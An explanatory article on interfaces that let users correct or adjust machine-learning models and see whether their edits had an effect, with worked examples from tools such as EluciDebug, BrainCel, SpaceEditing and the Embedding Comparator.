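# Interfaces that show users whether their edits to a model's behaviour had an effect

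## What counts as an edit to a model, and as an effect?

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most people use such models without changing them, but some tools let users change how a model behaves, by correcting its answers or adjusting something inside it, and then show them what the change did. The field that studies these tools is usually called interactive machine learning.

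Fails and Olsen introduced the term "interactive machine learning" to researchers in human-computer interaction in 2003 with a system called Crayons, according to *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues). A Crayons user brushes over parts of a photograph to mark some pixels as foreground and others as background. The system trains a classifier on those strokes and shows how it divides the whole image. Most users in the studies looked for misclassified areas and brushed over those next. In this loop, the user sees an output and makes an edit, the model updates, and the user judges the result. *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning* (Dudley and Kristensson, 2018) calls this loop "set-and-check".

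Traditional machine learning also has a feedback loop, but it is slow. Amershi and colleagues describe a project in which specialists grouped protein structures, met the biochemists who needed the grouping, noted objections ("this cluster is too small"), and adjusted the parameters before the next meeting. In interactive machine learning, each update is quick and makes a small change to one aspect of the model. Small changes suit exploration but are easy to miss. Dudley and Kristensson compare the work to moving an object with high or variable inertia along a path. A single push may produce little or no response, and it takes a series of pushes to move the object along.

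### Kinds of edit

An edit is any deliberate change a user makes to alter a model's behaviour. Some edits change the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and applies to every input. Others leave the weights alone and act only while the model is running. *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues, 2019) makes much the same distinction between shaping a model, which modifies its parameters, and shaping an individual decision, which does not.

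Correcting a label is the simplest edit that changes the weights. When a user paints a brushstroke in Crayons or moves a message out of the junk folder, the tool adds the corrected example to its training data and retrains. Labels take little effort to give, but they carry little information about why the model went wrong. People can often give more detailed feedback. Amershi and colleagues report that when researchers showed volunteers paper mock-ups of an email classifier and let them comment freely, the volunteers gave about 500 pieces of feedback, many of them about which words the classifier should use and how much each should count.

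That second sort of advice amounts to reweighting a feature, which is any property of the input that the model uses, such as the presence of a word. Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, built an email program in which users could add a keyword, delete one, or move a slider to make one count for more. A word-counting classifier of this kind learns numbers for individual words, so the edit reaches the model's parameters directly or through retraining.

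For image models, users can edit a saliency map instead of keywords. A saliency map is a heatmap laid over the input that marks the parts that most influenced the prediction. A user who finds that a network recognises boats by the water around them can redraw the map so that it covers the boat. In DeepFuse, the system in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), the user collects cases where the network relied on the wrong objects, corrects the boundary of the highlighted area, and trains the network further on the corrected maps.

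Users can also edit a model by moving a point in its latent space. A neural network passes each input through a series of layers, and each layer encodes the input as a list of numbers, called activations. This list is the input's representation. The numbers act as coordinates, so a list of several hundred numbers fixes a point in a space of several hundred dimensions, called the latent space. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to lie close together there. A projection shows this space as a two-dimensional map, which preserves some of the relations between the points and distorts others. *SpaceEditing* (Wei, Xia and colleagues, 2022) lets users drag thumbnails of images across such a map. Dragging a thumbnail changes only the map, so the system then finds reference points near the thumbnail's old and new positions and retrains the network to move the image's representation in the full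 space towards its new neighbours and away from its old ones.

A developer can also change a stored fact. If a language model keeps naming a company's former chief executive, a small calculated adjustment to some of its weights can make it name the successor without full retraining.

Steering, by contrast, changes a model's output by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it runs. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) puts such directions behind sliders in a writing tool, so that a user can make a draft warmer or shorter. Returning the slider to zero removes the intervention, because steering doesn't change the weights. Rewriting a system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts, also leaves the weights unchanged. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) had 80 people write a system prompt for a companion meant to give emotional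 support. Participants could revise the prompt, and each revision produced a different character from the same network.

An edit to the weights applies to every later input, including inputs the user never considered. An edit that acts at run time is easier to test, because the tool can run the same model on the same input with and without the edit.

### One deleted word, four questions

Suppose an email filter uses naive Bayes to sort a user's messages into Inbox and Junk. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) chose this method for their own email classifier in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, partly because its arithmetic is simple enough to explain to users. For each folder, the filter takes the share of past mail that belongs there and multiplies it by the frequency, in that folder, of each word in the new message. It then puts the message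 in the folder with the larger product.

The designer's past junk contained many fake bills. "Invoice" makes up 20 of every 1,000 words in Junk and 2 of every 1,000 in Inbox, so a single appearance multiplies the odds of Junk by ten. Real clients also write about invoices, so the designer deletes the word from the filter's list. The table tracks three messages that each contain the word once, assuming that the folders are equal in size and the frequencies of all other words stay fixed.

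| Message | Odds from its other words | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New client asks about a bill | 4 to 1 for Inbox | Junk, 71% | Inbox, 80% |
| Old client confirms payment | 30 to 1 for Inbox | Inbox, 75% | Inbox, 97% |
| Carefully worded fake bill | 2 to 1 for Inbox | Junk, 83% | Inbox, 67% |

**Was my edit received?** The word vanishes from the list, and perhaps a line of text confirms the deletion. This shows only that the interface recorded the request. If the designer had deleted "regards", a word about equally common in both folders, the filter would have accepted the edit and gone on sorting as before. Stumpf and colleagues had a similar problem in earlier work, where they turned users' advice into constraints on the classifier. Sometimes the classifier already satisfied the constraints, so its behaviour did not change. In their 2008 experiment with 43 students,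 16 complained that the system learned too little from them. The researchers concluded that users expect a system to heed their suggestions and expect to see that it has.

Whether a model has changed can depend on where one looks. The filter's confidence about the old client's message rose from 75% to 97%, but the message stayed in the Inbox, so an interface that showed only folders would show no change. Steering, by contrast, changes the output but not the weights. It helps to distinguish changes in a model's numbers from changes in its behaviour, which include changes in its confidence. A before-and-after display can cover either kind. The term here means any part of an interface that shows the model's state or output before an edit beside its state or output afterward.

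Strictly, an edit's effect is the difference between what the model does with the edit and what it would have done without it. A before-and-after display shows only the first of these. Suppose a designer deletes "invoice" from a mail filter and moves forty misfiled messages the same afternoon. The filter retrains on all the changes at once, and a new client's message now lands in the Inbox. The deletion may have caused this, or the forty corrections alone may have.

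To measure an edit's effect, someone has to train a second copy of the model that is the same except for the edit, then compare the two. Stumpf and colleagues did this after their experiment. For each participant, they trained one classifier on the participant's folder assignments alone and another on the same assignments plus the keyword edits. They compared the two on a held-out set of 1,051 emails, which they had kept out of training to make the test fair. The keyword edits helped in 60% of cases. Accuracy rose by 45% in the best case and fell by 47% in the worst, so users who assumed that their careful advice had improved the filter would often have been wrong.

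The same researchers found that a simple before-and-after comparison could be misleading. They tracked one participant's baseline classifier, which used no keyword edits, as they trained it on more emails labelled with the correct folders. Its accuracy swung wildly until it had seen about 70 emails. At the 51st, accuracy dropped sharply, and the classifier went from correctly filing many of one folder's messages to correctly filing almost none. A user who had adjusted a keyword at that moment could reasonably have blamed the edit for the drop.

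Language models add another source of confusion because they can give different answers to the same prompt, so two drafts can differ even if nobody touched a control. Mallavarapu and Gu derive their sliders from this variation among drafts. Users can change too. Amershi and colleagues describe music students who learned to give clearer examples while training a system to turn gestures into sound. Some also adjusted their goals to suit what the system could do. Such users may be happier with the result for reasons that have little to do with their latest edit.

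**Did anything else change?** The fake bill now reaches the Inbox. This is a side effect, a change in behaviour that the edit caused and the user did not ask for, and the designer will not see it until such a bill arrives. In the email experiment, 12 of the 43 students complained that the filter reacted too much. One wrote, "A small change swung most of the inbox emails to a given folder." In another study that Amershi and colleagues review, users who adjusted single words in a text classifier had trouble understanding why its predictions changed for seemingly unrelated items. Prompts have the same problem. *Gensors* (2025) points out that when one prompt contains several principles, it is hard to tell how editing one of them affects the others.

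To find side effects, users have to look at cases they were not thinking about, which is a good reason to keep a held-out set. But the set has to resemble the inputs the model will receive later, and Dudley and Kristensson cite earlier work suggesting that ordinary users may be particularly ill suited to choosing such a set. The designer would probably test the filter on clients' messages, since those prompted the edit, and would be unlikely to think of testing it on fake bills.

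### Trust and understanding

A user might get correct answers to all four questions from a tool and still misunderstand the model, so trust and understanding need to be measured separately. Trust is a user's stated willingness to rely on a model, and researchers usually measure it by asking. Understanding is how well a user can predict or describe what the model does, which has to be checked against the model itself.

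Kulesza and colleagues tested how well people understood their email classifier after working with it. They gave participants three short messages and told them that a classifier had learned from these alone. Participants then read twelve new messages and wrote down which of two topics the classifier would assign to each, and why. The researchers scored only the reasons, because anyone could guess the topics.

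Trust can rise for reasons that wouldn't improve a user's score on that test. Suppose the designer's filter displays "Thanks, your feedback has improved your filter" after each deletion. The message is polite and suggests that somebody is listening, so the designer may well feel more inclined to rely on the filter, but it doesn't help predict where the next invoice will go. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) cites research showing that even an explanation that misdescribes a model can raise trust.

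The 2025 companion study is a possible but weak example of an interface that raised users' trust without improving their understanding. Before chatting, half of the participants saw a chart of the personality traits that their system prompt had activated inside the model. Karny and colleagues asked everyone after the chat how far they trusted the chatbot. Those who had seen the chart averaged 5.60 out of 7, against 5.13 for the rest, but felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. The change in trust from before the chat to after it did not differ between the groups, so the chart may not have caused the higher ratings. Participants also made their checkable predictions before the chart appeared, so those predictions can't show whether it improved their understanding.

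Understanding can also improve while trust stays the same or falls. In the 2026 experiment with 246 people, those who saw a display of the model's traits judged its behaviour somewhat more accurately than those who did not, but trust rose only in the group without a display. Karny and colleagues scored accuracy against readings of the model's activations, the same kind of reading the display showed, so part of the gain may come from learning to read the display. Even so, a designer who learns from a good display that the filter now lets fake bills through would understand the filter better and have reason to trust it less.

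## How did early tools show that a correction had registered?

E-mazing, an email program that Stumpf and colleagues tested in 2008, looked like an ordinary mail client. Below the list of messages, a panel showed the ten keywords that best explained the classifier's choice of folder for the selected message. Users edited the keywords there, and the slider for a word's importance ran from "Do Not Change" to "Increase a lot!!". When they pressed Apply, the program sorted the inbox again and highlighted in red every message whose predicted folder had changed. Each time they filed a message, a status panel described the possible benefits and risks of their changes. An Undo button reversed the last action.

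The highlighting made changes easy to see, but the classifier started with only ten examples in each folder, so its early predictions swung widely and produced what the researchers called a "wall of red". The colour was the same whether a message had moved to the right folder or the wrong one, so users had to check for themselves. One participant compared the work to "1 step forward, 2 steps back". Participants used Undo for only about 1.3% of their keyword changes. They were more likely to use it when an edit had moved many messages to the wrong folders, which suggests that the highlighting helped some of them catch harmful edits.

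The way the program used keywords may explain why other participants felt that it learned too little from them. The program scored unsorted messages by the user's weighted keywords, picked the ten that most clearly fitted one folder, and gave them to the classifier as extra training examples. The slider did not set a word's weight in the classifier, and a user who moved the slider up for "resume" also taught the classifier every other word in those ten messages. The researchers later wrote that this method had frustrated users because it seemed to "disobey" their corrections.

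Fifteen of the 43 participants also wanted to know more about how the program worked. A common request was for a master list of each folder's keywords and their importance.

### Black dots and "why" questions

Two years later, members of the same group tried a quieter marker in a tool for researchers who label segments of interview transcripts by topic or type (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010, *Explanatory Debugging*). After each edit, a black dot appeared beside every prediction that had changed. The dot faded as later edits left that prediction unchanged, so users could tell recent changes from older ones.

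The researchers tested four versions of the tool with 74 participants. They considered the dots essential and included them in every version, so the experiment could compare only the other displays. The most successful version added a pie chart of the model's confidence in each prediction and a bar showing how often it used each label. With that version, participants' explanations improved their models by 18% on average, compared with models trained on their label corrections alone. Individual results ranged from a 33% loss to a 204% gain.

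*Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) describes a third prototype, which returned to email and red highlighting. Users could pick from a menu of nine questions, including "Why did so many messages turn red?" and "Why wasn't this message affected by my recent changes?" Some answers included a bar chart in which users could drag each word's bar up or down. The bar's original position stayed visible in a darker shade. This time the classifier set the word's weight close to the value the user had chosen.

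The classifier used about 6,000 words, so editing one of them might have no noticeable effect. To make the classifier more responsive, the researchers also treated the user's choice of folder as a new training example. This made effects easier to see, but users could less easily tell what had caused them, since the edit, the added example or both could have moved a message.

Twenty-two students used this prototype in pairs, talking as they worked. On average, a pair ran into 29 obstacles in 40 minutes. More than a quarter of these concerned how an edit affected, or failed to affect, later predictions. One student made "resume" a required word for a folder and then asked, "Why didn't it change it?" The written answers were little help because they described the classifier in general terms and stayed the same from one message to the next. Students asked most often for concrete advice on what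 to change, including previews of what an edit would do.

### Explanatory debugging

By 2015, Kulesza and colleagues had turned these lessons into a set of design principles. Under explanatory debugging, the system explains each prediction and the user corrects the model by editing the explanation. An explanation should describe the model truthfully and leave out nothing that the model uses, without overwhelming the reader. Four further principles govern corrections:

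- Users should be able to act on the explanation directly, instead of reading it in one place and making the correction in another.
- Every edit should be reversible, because users can make a model worse and because people learn by tinkering when mistakes are cheap.
- The system should always honour feedback. The researchers cite a study of learning thermostats in which people stopped giving feedback to a device that seemed to disregard it.
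- Small changes should be visible, since many edits have no large or obvious result and users may lose interest if they see none.

Their prototype, EluciDebug, sorted messages into two folders, Hockey and Baseball. It used naive Bayes, like the mail filter described earlier, but started with the ten most informative words. In the researchers' tests, going from ten words to fifty did not improve accuracy. The short list let the interface show users every word in the model, and gave each word more influence than a word in a model of 6,000.

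A chart called "Important words" gave each word one bar for Hockey and another for Baseball. Users could add words, remove them, or drag a bar to change how strongly a word counted towards a folder. A black line on the bar still showed the model's own estimate, and users could undo any number of these edits.

Dragging a bar changed a term that naive Bayes already contains. The classifier estimates a word's frequency in a folder by counting, and it adds a few imaginary occurrences, usually one per word, so that an unseen word does not get a frequency of zero:

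frequency = (p + F) ÷ (sum of all p + sum of all F)

Here F is the number of times the word appears in the folder's training messages, and p is its number of imaginary occurrences, which increases when the user raises the word's bar. The sums cover every word the classifier uses.

Suppose the ten words appear 90 times in the Hockey folder, and three of those are "period". Its frequency is (1 + 3) ÷ (10 + 90), or 4%. If it is also 4% in Baseball, the word has no influence. A user who knows that hockey games are divided into periods drags the Hockey bar up to 20%. The program matches this by raising p from 1 to 21, which gives (21 + 3) ÷ (30 + 90), or 20%. Each "period" in a message now multiplies the odds of Hockey by five.

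The edit also raised the denominator from 100 to 120, so the frequency of every other word in Hockey fell by a sixth. Messages that don't contain "period" can therefore move too. The table shows the effect on four messages, assuming the folders are equal in size and each listed word appears once.

| Words from the chart in the message | Before | After | Mark on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Period" and one other | Baseball, 75% | Hockey, 58% | Grey background |
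| Three others | Hockey, 60% | Baseball, 54% | Grey background |
| One other | Hockey, 90% | Hockey, 88% | Red down arrow |
| Two others | Baseball, 80% | Baseball, 85% | Green up arrow |

EluciDebug put a grey background behind any message whose predicted topic had just changed, and a tooltip gave the user's last action as the cause. Green arrows marked increases and red arrows marked decreases in the confidence of each prediction, the number of messages in each folder and the number classified correctly. Hovering over an arrow showed the size of the change, as in "Confidence increased by 9%".

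The tooltip was correct about the cause. The program recalculated its predictions after every action, and naive Bayes always gives the same answer for the same counts, so only the user's action could have changed the message's classification. The colours were easier to misread. If the last message in the table is really about hockey, its green arrow means that the classifier has become more confident in a mistake.

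EluciDebug also kept an edit from weakening as the user labelled more mail. If the user later labelled ten times as much, with words in the same proportions, a fixed p of 21 would leave "period" at about 5.5% in Hockey. EluciDebug scaled p up with the counts, which kept the word at 20%. Later examples therefore could not gradually correct a bad edit, so it was more important that users could reverse it themselves.

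### The 2015 experiment

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and asked them to make the classifier as accurate as possible in 30 minutes. Forty used EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word editing, so they could correct the classifier only by labelling messages. Both versions started with 1,185 unlabelled messages and five labelled ones in each folder.

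Participants with the full tool added about 34 words each, removed eight and adjusted 18. They labelled 47 messages on average, against 182 in the comparison group, and each of their actions improved the classifier about twice as much. The classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both false alarms and misses, rose by 0.34 percentage points per action with the full tool and by 0.16 without it. Final scores averaged 0.85 with the full tool and 0.77 without it.

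The advantage depended partly on the short word list. When the researchers retrained both groups' classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the comparison group's classifiers scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87, because that group had labelled almost four times as many messages. A tool that makes each edit more effective can therefore still produce a worse model than labelling more messages would.

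On the test of understanding described earlier, the EluciDebug group averaged 15.8 points out of 24, 52% more than the comparison group's 10.4. Most of the difference came from questions about words with no obvious link to a topic, on which the groups averaged 6.8 and 2.8 out of 8. But only the EluciDebug group had an "Important words" chart for the test messages, so some of the difference may reflect reading the chart rather than what participants had learned while using the tool. Both groups did badly on questions about folder size, which also affects the predictions. They averaged 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8, even though EluciDebug had displayed folder size in its explanations.

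The EluciDebug study's design cannot separate the effect of the arrows and grey backgrounds from that of the explanations. Either both groups had these markers, or the comparison version removed them along with the explanations and the word editing. Testing the markers would take two versions of EluciDebug that differed only in whether they marked changes.

Later work continued to use the prototype's principles. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) calls explanatory debugging the first framework to explicitly use explanations in this field. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022) adapted it to help people find and correct unfair predictions, and kept the requirements that users be able to reverse their edits and see the effects in small steps.

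### A record of every edit

EluciDebug's markers described only the latest action, so they did not show when several edits together had moved a message. The 2011 study had already raised this problem. BrainCel, a spreadsheet tool from 2015, kept a running record instead.

Sarkar, Jamnik and colleagues designed BrainCel, the spreadsheet tool described in *Interactive visual machine learning in spreadsheets*, for people with no training in statistics. The user selects rows that look correct and presses "Learn" to add them to the training set. BrainCel fills an empty cell by finding the few training rows most similar to that cell's row, a method called k-nearest neighbours, and taking the average of their values or the most common category. It colours each row from green to red according to its distance from its nearest training examples, and draws the rows as a network in which similar ones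 sit close together. When the user adds examples of three species of iris, for instance, one cluster in the network splits into two and then three.

Two line graphs below the spreadsheet gain a point as the user makes edits. "Discrepancy" measures how much the values in the training set differ from those in the whole spreadsheet. "Confusion" is based on the average distance between each row and its nearest training examples. Hovering over a point shows which action produced it, so a user can trace a jump in either line to a particular edit.

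The line can fall without the predictions getting better. Once the training set holds at least k rows, adding another can only reduce the distance to the nearest examples or leave it unchanged, so "Confusion" will fall or stay level even if the new row has the wrong species. The designers also left the vertical axis unlabelled so that users would focus on the direction of change instead of exact values, which makes a trivial improvement hard to distinguish from a large one.

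Sarkar and colleagues watched seven people from humanities departments fill in missing values, first in a plain spreadsheet version and then in the full version with graphs and a network. All seven completed both tasks. With the full version, they had less trouble choosing examples and working out how the model had responded, but its behaviour surprised them more often. The researchers thought participants' questions had become more sophisticated. One participant asked, "It's gotten that correct, but why is it still not confident about it?" Seven people are too few for a statistical comparison, and since everyone used the full version second, practice may account for some of the difference.

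Many participants using BrainCel added one row at a time and then asked for a new guess to see that row's effect. They had to ask because BrainCel did not update guesses it had already made, so a cell could still hold an answer from the earlier model after an edit.

### Networks without word weights

All of these tools relied on models whose workings people could inspect. EluciDebug could calculate the exact p that would give a word the height the user had chosen. A neural network usually has no single number for "invoice" or "period", because each word affects many activations, which combine with the effects of surrounding words. Kulesza and colleagues note that one could explain a network as if it were a simpler model, such as a decision tree, but the explanation would then describe a different model from the one making the predictions.

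*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) let people edit a text classifier by switching off features it had learned. Each network reduced a text to 30 numbers, or features, and a final layer weighed these to choose a category. For each feature, the tool displayed a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most strongly. If a cloud full of phrases such as "love my" and "loves his" counted towards negative reviews, a person could switch that feature off, and the tool would set the feature's connections to the output to zero. In the experiments, people's judgements of the word clouds improved networks trained on small or biased datasets.

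Switching off a feature in *FIND* is as definite an edit as deleting a word, but people have to infer what the feature does from a sample of phrases. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) reports that seeing more of a model's workings can improve people's understanding but also adds mental effort, which may leave them doubting whether they have understood. *FIND* also retrains the final layer after the edit, so the remaining weights change as well. Isolating the disabled feature's contribution would take a second copy of the model, retrained with the feature left on.

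These markers are easy to adapt to neural networks. A tool can save a network's predictions, compare them with the new ones and put a grey background behind those that flipped, all without inspecting the weights. It can also save the old weights and restore them if the user chooses Undo. Making the network follow a correction is harder, because retraining on the corrected example may shift its output towards the correction without fully matching it. The tool then has to test the retrained network to measure the change.

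## Can a map of the model's internal representations show what an edit changed?

A map of a retrained network's latent space might show how the network now groups its inputs, which checking its predictions does not reveal. SpaceEditing, the system in which users drag thumbnails of images, draws such a map before and after each round of retraining. However, points on a map can move for reasons unrelated to the edit, sometimes even when the network has not changed.

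### From a drag to a retrained network

Wei and colleagues built SpaceEditing around ResNet18, a standard image classifier pretrained on other images. They froze its first few layers and trained the rest to sort pictures into four classes. One of its last layers encodes each picture as 512 numbers, which the tool reduces to two using Isomap. Isomap links each point to its nearest neighbours and measures the distance between any two points along the chain of links between them. It then lays the points out in two dimensions, preserving those distances as closely as possible.

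Each thumbnail on the map has a coloured dot showing the class the network predicts. A pink box marks a wrong prediction, and when the user hovers over an image, a line and a circle show roughly where its correct class lies. The user drags images one at a time or in groups and presses Update. The network retrains, a new map appears, and two boxes show the accuracy before and after the update.

The tool has to translate each drag into a change in all 512 numbers. Call the dragged image's full representation m. The tool finds the few images of the same class that lie nearest to the new position on the map, and combines their full representations, p₁, p₂ and so on, into a target P:

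P = p₁ ÷ ‖m − p₁‖² + p₂ ÷ ‖m − p₂‖² + …

Here ‖m − p₁‖² is the squared distance between the two representations in the full space, so closer neighbours count for more. The tool builds a repelling point N in the same way, from the images of other classes that lay nearest to the old position. During retraining, each dragged image adds a penalty, or loss, which the training tries to reduce:

loss = max(‖m − P‖² − ‖m − N‖² + δ, 0)

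The loss is zero when the squared distance to P is smaller than the squared distance to N by at least the margin δ. The tool adds this loss to the ordinary classification loss, with a weight on each.

An average position would require dividing each weight by the total so that the weights sum to one, but the printed formula for P leaves out this step. Suppose each representation has only two numbers and the user drags an image at (2, 0). Two images of its own class, at (4, 0) and (2, 4), are near its new position on the map, and two of another class, at (2, 1) and (1, 0), were near its old one. The squared distances to the first pair are 4 and 16, which gives weights of 1/4 and 1/16. The table shows the loss calculation with a margin of 1.

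| | Formula as printed | Weights divided by their total |
|---|---|---|
| Target P | (1.125, 0.25) | (3.6, 0.8) |
| Repelling point N | (3, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Squared distance from image to P | 0.83 | 3.2 |
| Squared distance from image to N | 2 | 0.5 |
| Loss | 0 | 3.7 |

With the division, P falls between the two images of the right class, and the loss pulls the dragged image towards them. Without it, the loss is already zero, so this drag would add nothing to the retraining even though the image is still beside the wrong class. The software may well include the division, since the networks in the case studies did respond to edits.

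The translation also limits what a user can express. P contains only images of the dragged image's own class, so dragging a picture into another class's cluster does not relabel it. The tool picks the reference images by their positions on the map, so the edit can be misleading if the map is. *Fine-tuning Deep Neural Networks by Interactively Refining the 2D Latent Space* (2022), an earlier demonstration by the same team, also had people move points on a map. Wei and colleagues report that the earlier method did not act directly on the full representations and that its effect was not significant.

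### Eight users and three sets of pictures

Wei and colleagues tried SpaceEditing on three small datasets, each with four classes.

| Pictures | Training, validation and test images (approximate) | Who made the edits | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Chinese bronzes | 400, 150, 250 | One archaeologist | 45 minutes |
| Household waste | 400, 100, 200 | One deep-learning researcher | 25 minutes |
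| Heads facing up, down, left or right | 400, 100, 200 | Six graduate students | 20 minutes |

The archaeologist expected the network to confuse bronzes from the late Shang and early Western Zhou dynasties, and he found no clear boundary between them on the map. He divided the centre of each class into smaller groups by features such as shape, then dragged outlying images to where they seemed to belong. Most of the students, who were beginners in deep learning, pulled scattered images towards the middle of their class. One student concentrated on heads facing left and right, which the network had mixed up.

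The deep-learning researcher's first edit changed little. He moved a few stray images towards their clusters and retrained for eight epochs (passes through the training images). He guessed that he had moved too few. Next he dragged the misclassified images towards correctly classified ones, tightened each class and retrained for 12 epochs. Accuracy rose, and it rose again after a third round in which he separated one class from the rest. He had changed both the edits and the length of training between the first and second rounds, so he could not tell from the accuracy boxes which change had raised accuracy.

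Wei and colleagues also retrained each network without edits, which controls for the effect of the extra training. In all three cases the edited network scored higher than the unedited one, and its map had clearer gaps between the classes. The team does not report repeating the runs, though accuracy can vary by chance from one run to the next.

Even a reliable gain would not show that the network had learned from human knowledge, because the unedited network was also trained without the extra loss, which rewards separation between classes. SpaceEditing marks each wrong prediction and points to the correct class, so a program could make many of the same drags without using any knowledge of bronzes. Comparing the archaeologist's edits with automatic ones would show how much his expertise added.

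The maps are weaker evidence than the scores. Wei and colleagues assume that the network has learned an edit if the new map resembles the user's arrangement, but they do not state whether the maps show training or test images. Their instructions mention editing "training sets", which suggests that users dragged training images. The extra loss pushes those images towards their own class and away from others. Gaps between classes on a map of training images may therefore show only that training separated those images, while new images remain as mixed as before. A map of test images would be better evidence that what the network learned applies to new images.

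Wei and colleagues judged users' understanding from interviews alone. All six students felt the network had learned their "knowledge", and said the process had helped them understand the idea of a latent space. The researchers did not test whether any of the eight users could predict how the retrained network would classify a new picture.

### Why a map can change when the model has not

Two of the most popular projection methods, t-SNE and UMAP, rely partly on chance, so they can give a different map each time they run on the same data. *Emblaze* (Sivaraman, Wu and Perer, 2022) describes a researcher who used UMAP to project 1,500 patches of mammograms five times, always from the same model. One patch labelled as a lesion landed among the normal tissue in four maps but not in the fifth. A group of patches had one shape in three maps and a different one in the other two. If a tool had shown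 two of these maps as "before" and "after", a user could easily have mistaken their differences for the effect of an edit.

A projection can also rotate or mirror the whole map, because the data don't determine its orientation. Every point then moves, although the distances between points stay the same. In *Visual Comparison of Language Model Adaptation*, Sevastjanova, Cakmak and colleagues (2022) tried drawing a line from each word's position in one model to its position in another, but gave up the design because rotation made even minor changes hard to read. Isomap doesn't need a random start, but it can still produce a mirror image. After the archaeologist's edits, the bronzes ran from left to right in order of age, which may be informative, although the direction is arbitrary.

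The third problem is that a flat map has to distort distances. In three dimensions, four points can all be equally far apart, like the corners of a triangular pyramid, but on a page at most three can. If the four points are placed at the corners of a square, the diagonal pairs end up 41% further apart than the others, even though all the distances are equal in the data. A slight change in the model can alter which pairs the projection stretches. Isomap is especially prone to this because one new link between two clusters can shorten the path between many pairs of points and pull the clusters together.

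Users may not look for such faults when a map shows what they hoped for. According to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), people prefer maps that "catch the eye", and visible separation between classes helps a map do this. The review also notes that there have been relatively few studies of how people use these maps.

Specialists are often more suspicious of these maps. For *Embedding Comparator*, Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2019) interviewed 13 people who regularly work with embeddings, a common name for representations. Several distrusted t-SNE, a method for drawing such maps, because its settings and randomness could produce very different pictures. One had stopped using it and complained, "You can tease apart whatever you want from t-SNE."

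### Comparing neighbours instead of positions

One remedy is to compare each point's nearest neighbours in the two models' full latent spaces, rather than its position on the map. Rotating or mirroring a latent space doesn't change a point's neighbours, and the comparison involves no projection. The two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions, as long as both models encode the same inputs.

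The Embedding Comparator does this for every word or other item that two models have in common. It lists the item's k nearest neighbours in each model and divides the number of neighbours on both lists by the number on either list:

overlap = neighbours in both lists ÷ neighbours in at least one list

This ratio, called the Jaccard similarity, runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. The tool uses 50 neighbours unless the user chooses another number.

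Boggust and colleagues worked with a researcher who had trained a network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The network started with general-purpose representations of English words and adjusted them as it learned. Before training, the words closest to "bore" included "carrying" and "containing". Afterwards they included "boredom", "boring" and "dull". Names such as "europe" hardly changed. The table shows how the measure works with four neighbours for each word, most of them invented to keep the example small.

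| Word | Four nearest before | Four nearest after | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| bore | carrying, containing, drilling, dull | boredom, boring, dull, tedious | 1 ÷ 7 = 0.14 |
| europe | asia, continent, france, germany | asia, britain, france, germany | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 |

Scores on this scale can seem low. The word "europe" keeps three of its four neighbours but scores only 0.60, and a word that kept half its neighbours would score 0.33.

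The Embedding Comparator sorts all the words by this score and shows the most and least changed first, so the user doesn't have to guess which words to check. For each word, a small panel plots its surroundings in each model and lists the neighbours that the models share and those that appear in only one. In the film-review case, the researcher found that "7" had moved closer to positive adjectives, because reviewers gave scores out of ten. More surprisingly, "generous" had become more negative, because the training reviews contained remarks about a film deserving two stars if the reviewer was "being generous".

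A side effect like this would be hard to find on a map of thousands of dots. But the overlap score doesn't show whether a change is good or bad, so the researcher had to go back to the reviews to interpret it.

The result also depends on k, the number of neighbours compared. When Boggust and colleagues compared words in books from the 1900s and the 1990s, "les" looked stable with a small k because it had the same few French words around it in both periods. Months and days of the week looked stable with a large k. A tool that reports a single overlap figure therefore needs to give k as well.

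Overlap can also miss large movements. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that a tight group of points can move far together while each keeps the same nearest neighbours. This matters for tools like SpaceEditing, whose users often want to move one class away from another. Such an edit could succeed completely and still leave most overlap scores near 1.

A low score also does not show that the edit caused the change, because retraining usually involves some randomness, which can rearrange neighbours by itself. A researcher could check whether 0.14 is unusually low for "bore" by retraining two copies without the edit and measuring the overlap between them. If that overlap were also about 0.14, the score would not be evidence that the edit had an effect.

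### Drawing two maps that users can compare

Neighbour lists are precise but show little of the overall layout, so most tools keep a map and try to make it more stable. The Embedding Comparator draws its overview with PCA, which plots the points along the two directions in which the data vary most. Boggust and colleagues chose PCA because it gives the same result every time and preserves the overall layout better than t-SNE.

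Emblaze aligns its maps of different models. It can project several models together, using a version of UMAP that penalises movement of points from one map to the next. It then uses Procrustes alignment, which rotates and scales the maps to bring matching points as close together as possible. When the user switches between models, the points glide from their old positions to their new ones.

The animation could still exaggerate a harmless movement, so Emblaze also draws a line, called a Star Trail, along each point's path. The line is wider and darker when more of the point's neighbours in the full space have changed. In the example above, "bore" lost three of its four neighbours and would get a wide, dark trail, while "europe" lost one neighbour and would get a fainter trail. A long but faint trail means that a point has moved far across the map but kept most of its neighbours. Hovering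 over a point draws lines to its neighbours in the full space, so the user can see where the map has placed them far apart.

An alignment method that penalises movement will make some real changes look smaller, and the user cannot tell how much smaller from the map alone. One person whom Boggust and colleagues interviewed had used Procrustes alignment before and was reluctant to use it again, after struggling to tell real results from effects of the method.

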